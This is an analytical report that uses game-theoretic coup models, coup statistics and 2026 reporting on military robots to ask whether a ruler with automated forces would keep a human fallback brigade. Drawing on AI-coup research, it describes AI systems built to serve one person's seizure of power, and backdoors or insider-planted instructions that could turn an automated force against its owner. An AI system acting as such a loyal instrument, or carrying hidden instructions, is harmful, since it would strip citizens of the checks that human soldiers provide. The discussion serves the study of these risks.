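# Whether Rulers with Automated Forces Would Keep Human Units They Could Not Fully Control

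## Automated forces, human fallback units and the fear of a coup

Suppose a ruler has replaced almost all his soldiers and police with armed machines, but has kept one human brigade of 3,000 in barracks outside the capital. A faulty software update stops the machines, and his engineers need three days to restart them. Until then, the brigade is the only organised armed force in the country. It can guard the palace, stay in barracks while a crowd walks into the palace, or arrest the ruler itself.

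Would a ruler who saw that week coming keep the brigade? If he did, would needing it for three bad days change how he behaves during the rest of the year? These questions belong to the study of coups, the part of political science that asks why armed people obey rulers, abandon them or replace them. No ruler has faced the choice in this form, because no state has replaced its soldiers with machines. Scholars do have formal models, statistics on coups by human armies, and the record of rulers who acquired a more loyal force and had to decide what to do with the old one. Applying any of this to machines means reasoning by analogy.

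### The basic terms

The machines in the example are an *automated force*, meaning armed machines that can do most of the work of soldiers or police without a human carrying out each order. The brigade is a *fallback unit*, a human armed unit that the ruler keeps mainly for use when the automated force fails. The faulty update causes a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause disables or misdirects many machines at once because they share software, suppliers or communications. Unrelated breakdowns spread over many weeks are a maintenance problem instead.

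A *coup* is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the ruler. Soldiers *defect* when they decline to defend the ruler against others, without seizing power themselves. Defection is much easier, because plotters have to recruit, keep secrets and move first, while a unit that defects only has to stay where it is. *Coup-proofing* is anything a ruler does to make soldiers less likely to attempt a coup, or to succeed if they do.

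Suppose the brigade's commander asks for double pay on the second day and gets it. The brigade has *leverage*, meaning it can extract something from the ruler by threatening to withhold help or to act against him. A *check* is leverage that reliably changes what a ruler does before he does it, and that he cannot easily remove. The brigade's leverage is not a check if the ruler grants the double pay but goes on jailing whomever he likes and dissolves the brigade a month later.

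### The claim that rulers will stop needing people

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even a dictator relies on many people for his military strength, and that their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has limited rulers throughout history. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically feasible to replace these people with systems loyal to one person, who would then have nobody to win over. *AI-Enabled Coups* concludes that such a ruler could replace every human around him, including his closest allies. On that view, any remaining human units are left over from before automation, and the ruler will eventually dissolve them.

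The claim carries heavy conditions. It requires AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can fully replace human soldiers. Forethought cites many researchers and industry leaders who think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, and concedes that others disagree. Nor do the authors expect machines to be loyal to a ruler by default, since they foresee pressure to build systems that obey the law. They fear that this pressure will give way. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can insist that the machines obey him. Engineers will struggle to specify what a machine should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal. War, or the threat of it, may rush the whole business. (They also use "coup" more broadly, so that it covers a head of state who illegally throws off limits on his own power. Here the word keeps the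 narrower sense above.)

Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, provided the plotters kept other forces from intervening, and concludes that an army's machines could endanger a government before the army is fully automated. The same reasoning applies to the human fallback unit. Three thousand soldiers are a few battalions, and a software fault would keep the automated forces from intervening without any effort by the plotters.

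*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a coup plot. It is about the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work piece by piece. The paper points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their police, intelligence services and military, which restrains governments in two ways. A government that antagonises its security forces too much, or harms the part of the population from which it recruits them, risks that those forces will remove it or let others do so. Whole organisations or single officers can also refuse to carry out orders. The paper argues that AI could weaken both restraints.

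That claim is more careful than saying that automation ends the ruler's dependence, and it is probably better. The two restraints would also weaken at different rates. A brigade that takes no part in ordinary rule has almost no orders to refuse, but it could still overthrow the ruler, or stand aside, when the machines are down. Machines that can do the work free the ruler from needing people only if they keep working. Both works argue from how states depend on people today to what would follow if that dependence ended, and neither has an example of a state where it has ended.

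### How far armies had automated by late 2026

Ukraine's army uses machines for some work that soldiers used to do. Its Defence Ministry counted 31,398 missions by ground robots in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. The count comes from a system that awards units points for each successful mission. Units can spend these points on equipment, so they have a strong incentive to log their runs.

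Some of the robots fight. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes an operation in the summer of 2025 in which ground robots and drones took a Russian position and two prisoners with no infantry present. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, called it the first of its kind, which is hard to corroborate. He also gave a goal of replacing a third of infantry with drones and robots in 2026. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites Ukrainian officers who say that another robot, armed with a machine gun, held a front-line position for 45 days, though soldiers had to service and reload it every 48 hours. Kirichenko concludes that drones cannot replace infantry. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold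 territory, much as tanks do without infantry. In a larger attempt, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

A more basic limit for a ruler is that people still operate these robots. A human pilot miles away controlled the robots that took the prisoners, and the machine that held its position for 45 days was also remote-controlled. A soldier who operates a robot from outside the trench is still in the chain of command and can refuse an order as well as any infantryman can, so even a ruler with ten thousand such robots would depend on their operators.

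US plans for automated forces go further than anything the country has fielded. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports that $54.6 billion was sought for a related Pentagon group for fiscal 2027, up from $226 million. The command was still "a concept" in October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, although the Army had orders to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal 2028. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo of 30 November that sets October 2027 as the date for the command's first working version (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

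It is less clear how much these weapons may decide without a human. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg journalists who read the document and whose account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told them that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, but outsiders can seldom test such statements. Weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval are a real category, distinct from remotely operated drones, but public information does not always establish what a human did in a given attack, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. Campaigners in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*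 (2026) cite growing reports that armies already test and deploy such weapons.

No treaty specific to autonomous weapons prevents a ruler from automating their forces. On 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed in Geneva to work towards an accord by 2028. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed any commitment to make it binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

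Several armies are buying armed machines quickly, but none has an automated force that could replace its soldiers. Replacing police seems further off, and nothing in the military figures suggests otherwise. Robots that carry ammunition to a trench, or fire a machine gun from one, do not search houses, make arrests or face crowds that include children, which are the tasks that keep a ruler in power from day to day.

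### Why the machines may fail together

A ruler with thousands of machines could still lose all of them at once if they share a fault. In a hypothetical case, he has five divisions of machines, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of being out of action on any given day. All five will be out together on one day in ten billion, which he can ignore. But if a shared fault also disables every division on one day in 10,000, he loses everything about once in 27 years, or roughly once in a long reign. Buying a sixth division with the same software would not reduce that risk, because extra machines protect only against independent faults.

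Forethought gives a reason to expect military AI systems to share faults. One AI developer may pull far ahead of the others in weapons research. Its systems would then design most of the machines that an army buys, and in a hurry they may reuse the same techniques and software across most of those designs. A small number of vulnerabilities could then be enough to compromise most of the force. Forethought considers an attacker who disables some machines and takes over the rest, but a bug in shared code could also cause widespread failures without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of Windows computers around the world within hours.

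Machines also share a reliance on communications. Kirichenko writes that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. This is an advantage only because jamming is a routine danger to machines that depend on a radio link. An autonomous machine would be less exposed to jamming, though it may still need to receive orders, maps and updates.

Machines that run on the same AI model share its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. If a flaw from training makes one machine misread a situation, every other copy is liable to misread it too. Forethought makes a similar point about treachery: a whole AI workforce could derive from just a few compromised systems. Shared weights are a reason to doubt that many AI systems will fail independently, but we can't estimate from them how often armed machines would stop or turn on their owner.

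The argument for common-mode failure therefore has a sound mechanism but little evidence about frequency. A ruler cannot look up the chance of a three-day stoppage. He can try to lower it by buying from several suppliers, which Forethought recommends to governments for a different reason, to guard against machines that secretly answer to their makers. That helps only as far as the suppliers are independent. The only technical case for a human fallback unit is that soldiers share fewer points of failure with the machines than a second brand of machine would. That case weakens if the unit's radios, fuel deliveries and orders depend on the same network as the machines.

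### The ruler's four options

If the ruler disbands the brigade, it cannot remove him, but he will have no human troops to fall back on when the machines stop. He could not replace it in time, because raising and training a brigade takes far longer than three days. Disbanding suits a ruler who thinks a total stoppage is very unlikely, or who doubts that any crowd or rival could organise before the machines come back.

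The ruler can keep the brigade dormant, as in the opening example. It still trains and draws its pay, but he does not use it in ordinary rule. This preserves its full strength for a crisis, though he still faces what scholars call the guardianship dilemma, which is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to remove him.

A ruler can also keep the human brigade but weaken it. He might store its ammunition elsewhere, move its officers every year, or cut it to a few hundred soldiers. These are familiar coup-proofing methods, but soldiers without ammunition are also less able to protect him. Weakening the brigade is worthwhile only if some measures reduce its ability to stage a coup more than its ability to rescue him.

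The ruler's remaining option is to make the brigade a working rival to the machines by having it guard ministries and armouries every day. Setting separate armed forces against one another in this way is called *counterbalancing*, and each added force is a *counterweight*. The ruler then has armed people already in place if whoever runs the machines turns against him. But the brigade also gains daily practice, a presence in the capital, and regular chances to refuse orders.

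## Why soldiers able to save a ruler can also abandon or remove him

Under the guardianship dilemma, a ruler can either build a force that might turn on him or go without one and be exposed to everybody else. Costa Rica went without one, but few dictators have dared to, and many were overthrown by their own soldiers. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites research by Milan Svolik that found coups made up more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

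Scholars long concluded from this that a ruler with stronger enemies needs a stronger army, which is then more likely to overthrow him. If so, a stoppage would be most dangerous to the ruler when the crowd outside was largest. Two formal models, which are small games where each player chooses the action that benefits it most, give reasons to doubt that conclusion. Neither model includes machines, so applying them to an automated force is this report's own analogy.

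### A general who must also beat the enemy

McMahon and Slantchev's game has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler first picks a general from one of the country's social groups, knowing how able each candidate is, and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Finally, an enemy from outside the government, such as a foreign army or a domestic uprising, attacks whoever is in charge and threatens to destroy the government.

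Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, and being dead or in prison is worth 0. A loyal general who survives gets b, which is between 0 and 1 and is larger for members of groups the regime favours. Attempting a coup lowers the general's payoff by c, whether or not it succeeds. McMahon and Slantchev assume that b + c is less than 1, so every general would take power if success were certain.

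The chance of winning a fight is one side's strength divided by the strength of both sides together. Write s for the army's strength, which is the general's ability multiplied by his resources. Set the strength of the palace's own defences at 1, and call the enemy's strength T. A coup then succeeds with probability s/(s + 1), and the army beats the enemy with probability s/(s + T). A loyal general has to win one fight, while a disloyal one has to win two:

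Loyalty pays b × s/(s + T)

A coup pays s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c

Loyalty pays at least as well as a coup whenever T is at or above this threshold:

T* = (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)]

T* is the lowest level of enemy threat that keeps the general loyal. The stronger the army, the greater this threat must be. T* falls if the regime treats the general better or increases what he would lose in a coup. If T* is zero or less, the general stays loyal even without an enemy.

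A stronger enemy can keep a general loyal by making a coup less worthwhile. He has to fight the enemy whether he rebels or not, so a stronger enemy reduces the rewards of loyalty and of a coup in the same proportion. It does not reduce c, the loss he takes on by staging a coup. Against a strong enough enemy, he would bear all of that loss for power he would probably lose soon afterwards. If c were zero, T would cancel out and the enemy would have no effect on loyalty.

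McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b at 0.25, c at 0.30, a general 16 times as able as the ruler, and enemies of strength 1 and 4. With these values, their formulas imply that a ruler who worried only about the enemy would pay for an army of strength 4 against the stronger enemy. T*, the enemy strength below which the general attempts a coup, is 3.3 for that army, so the general stays loyal and the ruler can keep it. Against the weaker enemy, he would pay for an army of strength 3, but T* is then 2, so the general would attempt a coup. The ruler therefore cuts the army to about 2.2, the greatest strength at which the general stays loyal, which lowers his chance of beating the enemy from 75% to 69%.

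In the model, no coup happens when the ruler and the general both know how strong the enemy is. A ruler who foresaw a coup would shrink the army or command it himself rather than arm a general who would overthrow him. This may leave the army too weak for the enemy it faces, but the ruler never has to risk the general's disloyalty.

Coups return when only the general knows the enemy's strength. Suppose the ruler can't tell whether it is 1 or 4. If he arms the general for the small enemy, the general stays loyal either way, but the army beats the large enemy only 35% of the time instead of 50%. If he arms the general for the large enemy and it turns out to be small, the general attacks him. The ruler then has a 4% chance of surviving, because he must defeat an army four times as strong as his defences and then fight the enemy with his own poor generalship. He should therefore arm the general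 for the large enemy only if he thinks there is less than about a 4% chance that the enemy is small. He can't rely on the general to tell him, because the general wants more troops and so has a reason to report a large enemy.

The empirical evidence for this argument is weaker than the mathematical case. McMahon and Slantchev point to two statistical studies in which coups are rarer when a country is at war or in an international crisis. This fits their model because there is little disagreement during a war about whether an enemy exists. But the studies offer other explanations, such as soldiers at war having fewer opportunities to plot, and McMahon and Slantchev concede that disagreement about a threat is hard to measure directly.

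Mali is an awkward case for McMahon and Slantchev's model. In March 2012 soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in the middle of a rebellion. McMahon and Slantchev use the case to show that an enemy does not vanish after a coup, and Powell (2017) describes further Islamist gains that came to nearly half of Mali's territory. Yet the soldiers acted while facing a serious and visible enemy, which is when the model predicts that a general will stay loyal. Powell's account suggests that the model leaves out a motive for the coup. The army had been losing and had already questioned whether the government was committed to the fight. In the model, removing the ruler never improves the army's chances against the enemy. Soldiers who blame the ruler for their defeats may think it does, and so may a brigade that blames him for buying the machines that have just stopped working.

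### Soldiers who let the ruler fall

The general in McMahon and Slantchev's model cannot defect, because he always fights the enemy if he is still in command when it arrives. In Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), disloyal soldiers can choose between defection and a coup.

In Paine's model, a ruler whose only aim is to survive first chooses between a competent army and a "personalist" one, whose soldiers are tied to him personally but fight less well. Chance then determines how much the soldiers value the current ruler. Once they know this, they choose whether to stay loyal, stage a coup or defect.

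What a competent army does depends on five quantities, to which it is easiest to give plain letters:

- v is what the soldiers' position under the present ruler is worth to them.
- w is what their position will be worth if outsiders take over after the soldiers stood aside.
- g is the share of w that they keep if they fought for the ruler and lost.
- p is the chance that the army beats the outsiders if it fights.
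- k is the chance that a coup succeeds.

Loyalty pays p × v + (1 − p) × g × w

Defection pays w

A coup pays k × p + (1 − k × p) × g × w

The last line resembles McMahon and Slantchev's, because the plotters must still beat the outsiders after taking the palace. Paine derives two thresholds from comparisons of this kind in *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"*. Soldiers prefer loyalty to defection if v is at least w × [(1 − g)/p + g], and they prefer loyalty to a coup if v is at least k + (1 − k) × g × w. They stay loyal only if v meets both thresholds.

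Stronger outsiders lower p, which raises the first threshold, because soldiers who expect to lose must value the ruler a great deal before they will fight for him. Paine also assumes that stronger outsiders make a coup less likely to succeed, which lowers the second threshold. A large crowd therefore both deters a coup and encourages defection. McMahon and Slantchev modelled only coups, so they found only the effect that helps the ruler.

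Some invented numbers show how much w matters. Let p and g both be 0.5 and let k be 0.4. If the soldiers expect to do fairly well under the new regime (w = 0.5), they stay loyal only if v is at least 0.75, and otherwise they defect. If they expect the outsiders to purge the army (w = 0.1), they have little reason to defect, and v only has to reach 0.43, the level needed to prevent a coup. Fear of the outsiders makes the soldiers much easier to keep loyal, and the remaining danger to the ruler is that they will seize power themselves.

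The ruler compares the two armies by multiplying the chance that each stays loyal by the chance that it wins. Paine finds that the ruler should choose the competent army only if two conditions hold. The outsiders must be strong enough that a mediocre army won't do. And w must be below a maximum, above which a competent army is too likely to stand aside for its skill to be worth having, however strong the outsiders are. Paine concludes that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often outlast the regime, and less because of coups. Only radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime give a competent army a reason to save its ruler.

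A ruler in this model can easily mistake an absence of coups for safety. Suppose the soldiers' prospects under a new regime gradually improve. For some values of the other quantities, the risk of a coup rises, falls to zero and rises again, while the ruler's chance of survival never increases. Coups by a competent army at first become more likely, then stop altogether because the soldiers would now rather defect. The risk jumps back up when the ruler eventually switches to a personalist army.

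McMahon and Slantchev disagree with Paine about officers' skill. They think a ruler should always hire the ablest general available and control him by limiting his resources, because an incompetent general wastes whatever he gets. Of the 27 senior commanders under Saddam Hussein whom they traced after the Iran–Iraq war, 19 had kept their posts or been promoted. This counts against the idea that dictators discard able officers once the danger has passed, though it covers only one country and the fate of four of the commanders is unknown. It also doesn't show whether able officers will fight for a ruler when they could do well without him, which is Paine's question.

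### Adding the machines

Now suppose that machines handle every ordinary threat, such as border attacks and crowds, but do not guard the palace, so the ruler's defences against his own brigade are unchanged. A loyal commander is then certain to keep b, because the machines beat the enemy for him. A disloyal commander's payoff depends on whom the machines obey after the coup.

If the automated forces serve whoever holds power, a brigade commander who seizes it inherits their protection. With McMahon and Slantchev's numbers and a brigade of strength 4, loyalty is worth 0.25 to him and a coup 0.50. If the forces serve only the old ruler and stop fighting once he falls, the commander must face the enemy without them. Against an enemy of strength 4, his coup is then worth just 0.10, so he stays loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of a dictator who builds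 an automated army and police designed to follow orders with total loyalty. The commander's choice would depend heavily on whether they were loyal to that dictator personally or to whoever held his office.

McMahon and Slantchev also found that a ruler with a very weak enemy may do best to hire no general, if generals have little to lose and coups take few resources. They reasonably set this case aside because real rulers want generals when a threat is looming. But a ruler whose machines handle every enemy would normally be in this position. This gives some support to Forethought's expectation that such a ruler would have no further use for soldiers, at least until the machines fail.

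In Paine's model, a brigade's defection does no harm once machines can disperse the crowd without it. The brigade can still stage a coup, however. Paine assumes that coups are most likely to succeed when outsiders are weak, and machines on patrol would leave outsiders extremely weak.

If the machines also guard the palace, they might raise the ruler's defences from 1 to 20. A brigade of strength 4 would then have a 17% chance of taking the palace, and the expected value of a coup would be negative. In Paine's terms, k is close to zero, and soldiers who place any real value on their position will leave the ruler alone. He could then let the brigade have all the ammunition it wanted. In this example, defences of just 3.3 would be enough to keep the commander loyal, even with no enemy to fight.

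Unlike generals, the machines would not need favours in return. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) says that a leader need not worry about an autonomous weapon asking for a raise. The engineers who program it might ask for one, but that risk does not come from soldiers.

### When the machines stop

When the machines stop, the palace defences drop back to 1 and the brigade is again the only force that can fight an enemy. The table applies McMahon and Slantchev's payoffs to each stage, for a brigade of strength 4 with b = 0.25 and c = 0.30. It assumes that working machines serve whoever holds the palace.

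| Situation | Loyalty pays | A coup pays |
|---|---|---|
| No machines, enemy of 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Machines handle the enemy | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Machines also guard the palace | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Machines stop, enemy of 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Machines stop, enemy of 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Machines stop, no enemy | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the machines stop, the commander stays loyal when a strong enemy attacks and attempts a coup when nobody does. The ruler keeps the brigade to protect him from an uprising, but it is most tempted to remove him when the streets are empty, which is more or less the reverse of what he might fear. He would face the same danger if a crowd went home on the second day while the machines were still down. McMahon and Slantchev suggest something similar about wars, where an army equipped to meet a threat may put the regime in grave danger if that threat suddenly ends.

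A stoppage may also make a coup easier to attempt. If the systems that read officers' messages and track their vehicles are down too, c falls, and in this model an enemy produces loyalty only because of c. If c falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the minimum enemy strength that keeps this commander loyal rises from 3.3 to 40, a level hardly any crowd would reach.

On the other hand, the machines will probably come back. If they restart under the old ruler's control, plotters who have not killed or captured him by the third day will face the force that made a coup hopeless in the first place. Neither model includes this possibility. In an ordinary coup, defeated loyal units do not return to full strength within days. The prospect will deter the brigade less if its officers think they could take over the machines first or keep them switched off.

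The same prospect affects defection, which becomes a real threat again during a stoppage because the crowd can win if the brigade stands aside. In the earlier example, w was 0.5 and soldiers needed v to be at least 0.75. If they think there is an 80% chance that the machines will return and put the ruler back in power to punish them, the expected value of standing aside is only 0.1. If nothing else changes, the v they need falls to 0.15. Defection would therefore be a small risk for a ruler whose machines have never been down for long, but a large one if the machines might be gone for good.

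Apart from the restart, w would probably be high for a dormant brigade. It has taken no part in everyday repression, so the crowd has less cause for revenge. And a new government that inherits an army of machines built to obey the last ruler will want some armed people it can talk to. Both reasons are guesses about a situation nobody has seen, but if they are right, the brigade is the kind of army that Paine's rulers distrust, one that can expect to outlast the regime. Both models also treat the army as a single decision-maker, so they leave out how much harder a coup is to organise than defection. Three thousand soldiers with no warning of the stoppage would struggle to agree on a plot in three days.

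If an attacker took over the machines, a danger that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also raises, the brigade would however know that it faced a far stronger enemy. On McMahon and Slantchev's account, that favours loyalty. Paine's account probably implies the same, because an attacker with a working army of machines would not need soldiers and might well get rid of them. The brigade would then stay loyal to the ruler but would very likely lose.

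### Whether a stoppage creates differing beliefs

McMahon and Slantchev attribute coups to rulers and generals holding different beliefs about the enemy. A machine failure could well produce that difference, mostly because the ruler and the commander make their decisions at different times. In McMahon and Slantchev's game, the ruler sets the army's strength and the general then decides what to do with it. When both know how strong the enemy is, the ruler can fit the army to the threat. A ruler who keeps a human unit as a fallback can't do this, because he settles its size and equipment years before the failure, without knowing which enemy it will face. Its commander decides what to do with it during the failure, after seeing the enemy.

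Mathematically, this is the case in which only the general knows the enemy's strength. The ruler has to guess that strength when he arms the brigade, while its commander sees it before acting. Even if the two agreed on the size of the crowd that day, it would be too late for the ruler to correct the brigade's strength. In the running example, he would have to limit that strength to about 1.2 to be safe even in a quiet stoppage. The brigade would then beat an enemy of strength 4 only 23% of the time, compared with 50% for the brigade he would prefer. Whether such a weak unit is worth keeping depends on how often he expects each kind of stoppage.

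A stoppage can also cause ordinary disagreement. If the ruler's cameras and drones run on the same software as his armed machines, he loses sight of the city just as the brigade begins to patrol it, and must rely on the commander's reports. If he still has something to hand out, such as ammunition from a locked store, he must decide how much to release based on reports from the person who wants it. McMahon and Slantchev argue that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the army's own. That is a reason to keep some way of seeing the streets that does not depend on the machines, even if only a few policemen with telephones.

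The ruler and the brigade may also disagree about how long the machines will be down, and the ruler knows more because the engineers report to him. In McMahon and Slantchev's model the general always has the better information, so their result does not carry over directly. But the ruler would have the same trouble being believed that their general has. He would announce that the machines will be back by evening whether or not it was true, so a sensible commander would ignore him. A commander who expects the stoppage to last a month may then launch a coup that he would never have tried had he known that the repair was nearly finished. The ruler's best response is to restart a dozen machines, if he can, and drive them past the barracks to show that the repair is working.

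## When keeping a fallback unit makes a ruler safer

A ruler who disbands his human brigade never has to worry about what its commander will do in a stoppage. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

1. While the machines work, they do everything the ruler needs soldiers for.
2. A human unit strong enough to help him always carries some risk of a coup.
3. The machines rarely fail, and the ruler has safer ways to insure himself against a failure.

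To decide whether disbanding the unit would make him safer, the ruler needs at least rough figures for the risk of a coup and the risk that his automated forces fail. A small coup risk every year might be worse or better than a rare failure. The argument for disbanding the unit relies only on "some" coup risk and on failures that happen "rarely", and those words are too vague to settle the comparison.

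### Comparing the two risks

Five quantities are enough for a first comparison. Two of the letters had other meanings in the models above, so all five are defined afresh here:

- f is the yearly chance that the machines fail.
- s is the chance that a failure costs the ruler power if he has no human unit.
- c is the yearly chance that the unit carries out a successful coup while the machines work.
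- d is the chance that the unit turns on him during a failure.
- h is the chance that a unit which hasn't turned on him saves him from a threat that would otherwise be fatal.

His yearly risk of losing power is then:

Without the unit: f × s

With the unit: c + f × [d + (1 − d) × s × (1 − h)]

The bracket covers the two ways the ruler can fall once the machines are down. The unit may remove him, or it may leave him in place, but a fatal threat appears and the unit fails to stop it. A unit that stands aside leaves him as exposed as he would have been without it, so this kind of defection lowers h but does not raise d. The formula omits the unit's pay and any danger that is the same whether or not he keeps the unit.

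With the invented values f = 0.02, s = 0.5, c = 0.001, d = 0.2 and h = 0.8, the ruler's yearly risk is 1.0% without the unit and 0.66% with it. He therefore keeps it, even though it has a one-in-five chance of turning on him when he needs it. If failures are ten times rarer (f = 0.002), the risks become 0.10% and 0.156%, and he disbands the unit because its coup risk of 0.1% a year is as large as the entire risk he faces without it. With the other values fixed, the two choices are equally risky when f is about 0.0045, or one failure in 220 years.

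If c is zero, the unit poses no risk to the ruler in ordinary years, so f drops out and only the unit's conduct during a failure matters. That conduct can still make the unit worse than having none. In the example, he keeps it if d is below about 0.44, but if a failure had only a 10% chance of bringing him down, d would have to be below about 0.08.

The ruler cannot quickly learn f from experience. If f were 2%, he would still have a 36% chance of seeing no failure in 50 years. Because f multiplies the other terms, he should use the average of his estimates, weighted by probability. Suppose he thinks f is either 2% or 0.2%. He should keep the unit if he gives 2% at least a one-in-seven chance, so believing that failures are probably rare is not enough to justify disbanding it.

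### Whether the machines suffice in normal times

No army's machines meet this condition yet. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that they would make an authoritarian ruler safe even if they could do the work. It argues that autonomous AI will develop unpredictably, that its owners will be unable to punish it, and that its loyalty is only simulated. The last point seems weak, because a ruler wants obedience, and a machine that simulated loyalty throughout his rule would give him that.

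Unpredictability is a better objection, but it doesn't obviously favour keeping the brigade, which would very likely lose to machines that had turned on the ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways this could happen, including backdoors and instructions planted by insiders. It adds that enemies may find cyberattacks especially attractive because a successful one would give them control of the force as well as disable its owner. The brigade would be of much use only in failures where the machines stopped working. If f is 2%, the brigade is worth keeping only if at least 23% of failures are of this kind.

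Machines that work well may also leave the ruler safer after they stop. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts real pressure on the government. After ten years of that, few organised opponents would be left to exploit a three-day stoppage, and s would be low. But everyone in the capital would notice at the same time that the patrols had stopped, and a crowd that gathers for that reason needs very little organisation.

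### How much coup risk the unit carries

Historical statistics seem to offer a value for c. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. A yearly rate also requires a count of the years in which nothing happened. *Coups and regimes* includes those years, using a narrower dataset by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. It reports 491 attempts since 1950, 245 of them successful, in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about four attempts and two successes per 100 country-years.

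If c were 2%, the ruler in the example would face a yearly risk of 2.56% with the unit and 1.0% without it. The unit would make the ruler safer only if the machines failed more often than about once every 11 years. If the historical rate were the right value for c, the argument for disbanding the unit would be mostly right.

It is the wrong value, mainly because it describes different soldiers. The armies in the record fought wars, put down protests and guarded palaces, and no automated force protected the ruler from them. The leaders of an August 2026 mutiny in Niger were mostly soldiers deployed against jihadist groups, whose attacks had killed many of their comrades, according to an analyst in ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026). A dormant brigade would not have that grievance, since the machines do its fighting. If the machines also guard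 the palace, c may be close to zero, as the models above imply. However, the brigade's officers might have a different grievance, because they would know that the ruler was looking for a way to do without them.

The average also hides large differences between countries. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* contrasts Bolivia, which had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984, with authoritarian Mexico, which had none. In its account, soldiers mostly attempt coups when they expect to win, which helps explain why about half of attempts succeed. Rulers who fear a coup take precautions, so the record shows the risk that remained after those precautions. A ruler who kept a strong brigade without taking any could not count on a risk of only 2%. The rate also changes over time. AFP's *Africa coups* (2025) counts ten successful coups in Africa in five years, which is nearly four per 100 country-years.

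Counting every historical coup under c would also count some of the danger twice, because some coups happened during uprisings or military defeats, and a coup during a crisis belongs partly under d. In addition, c should include only the danger that the unit adds. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2026) finds that high-ranking officers are the largest group among coup leaders but that civilians lead a small number of coups, and disbanding the brigade would not remove those civilians.

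The definition of a successful coup is also awkward here. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so a brigade that shot the ruler on the first day of a stoppage but lost to the restarted machines on the third would count as having failed. The Cline Center uses a broader definition, which includes some coups by rebels and by sitting rulers, and its count of realised coups is nearly double. According to its version history, updates in January 2025 and February 2026 added a total of 161 events, most of them from re-examining other scholars' lists. A ruler can conclude from these figures only that 0.1% a year would be low for an ordinary army, and nobody knows whether it would be low for a dormant one.

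### Whether the unit would help in a failure

The closest historical equivalent to a stoppage with a crowd at the gates is what *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) calls the "dictator's endgame". A mostly peaceful mass movement demands that the ruler go, the police cannot contain it, and he has to turn to the army. The paper identifies 40 such cases between 1946 and 2014. The army used large-scale violence for the ruler in 19, shifted its loyalty in 15, and staged a coup in six. Even with the army's support, 12 of those 19 rulers were out of power within a year.

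A crude reading puts d at about 0.15, since six of the 40 armies staged a coup. The army fought and the ruler lasted the year in only seven of the other 34 cases, which makes h about 0.2. With these values and the rest of the example unchanged, a failure brings the ruler down 49% of the time with the unit and 50% without it. He should then keep the unit only if the machines fail about once a decade or more often.

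This result is much more pessimistic than the one from the invented numbers, and probably too pessimistic about h. Croissant and colleagues chose cases in which the police had already failed, so their sample leaves out any protest that ended early because people feared the army. They also measure whether the ruler survived a year, while a ruler waiting for a restart needs only three days. In Poland in 1970, soldiers and police suppressed a shipyard workers' uprising before the party leader's colleagues pushed him out, and suppressing the uprising is all a fallback unit would have needed to do. The figure for d, however, may be too optimistic. All 40 cases had a crowd in the streets, and the model by McMahon and Slantchev suggests that a commander is most tempted to turn on the ruler when there is no enemy to fight.

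Past removals of autocrats also favour disbanding, because soldiers have been a greater danger to rulers than the crowds they were supposed to stop. Croissant and colleagues cite data on autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012, in which coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third and nonviolent mass protest removed 7%. Since the 1980s, however, coups have become rarer and removals by protest more common.

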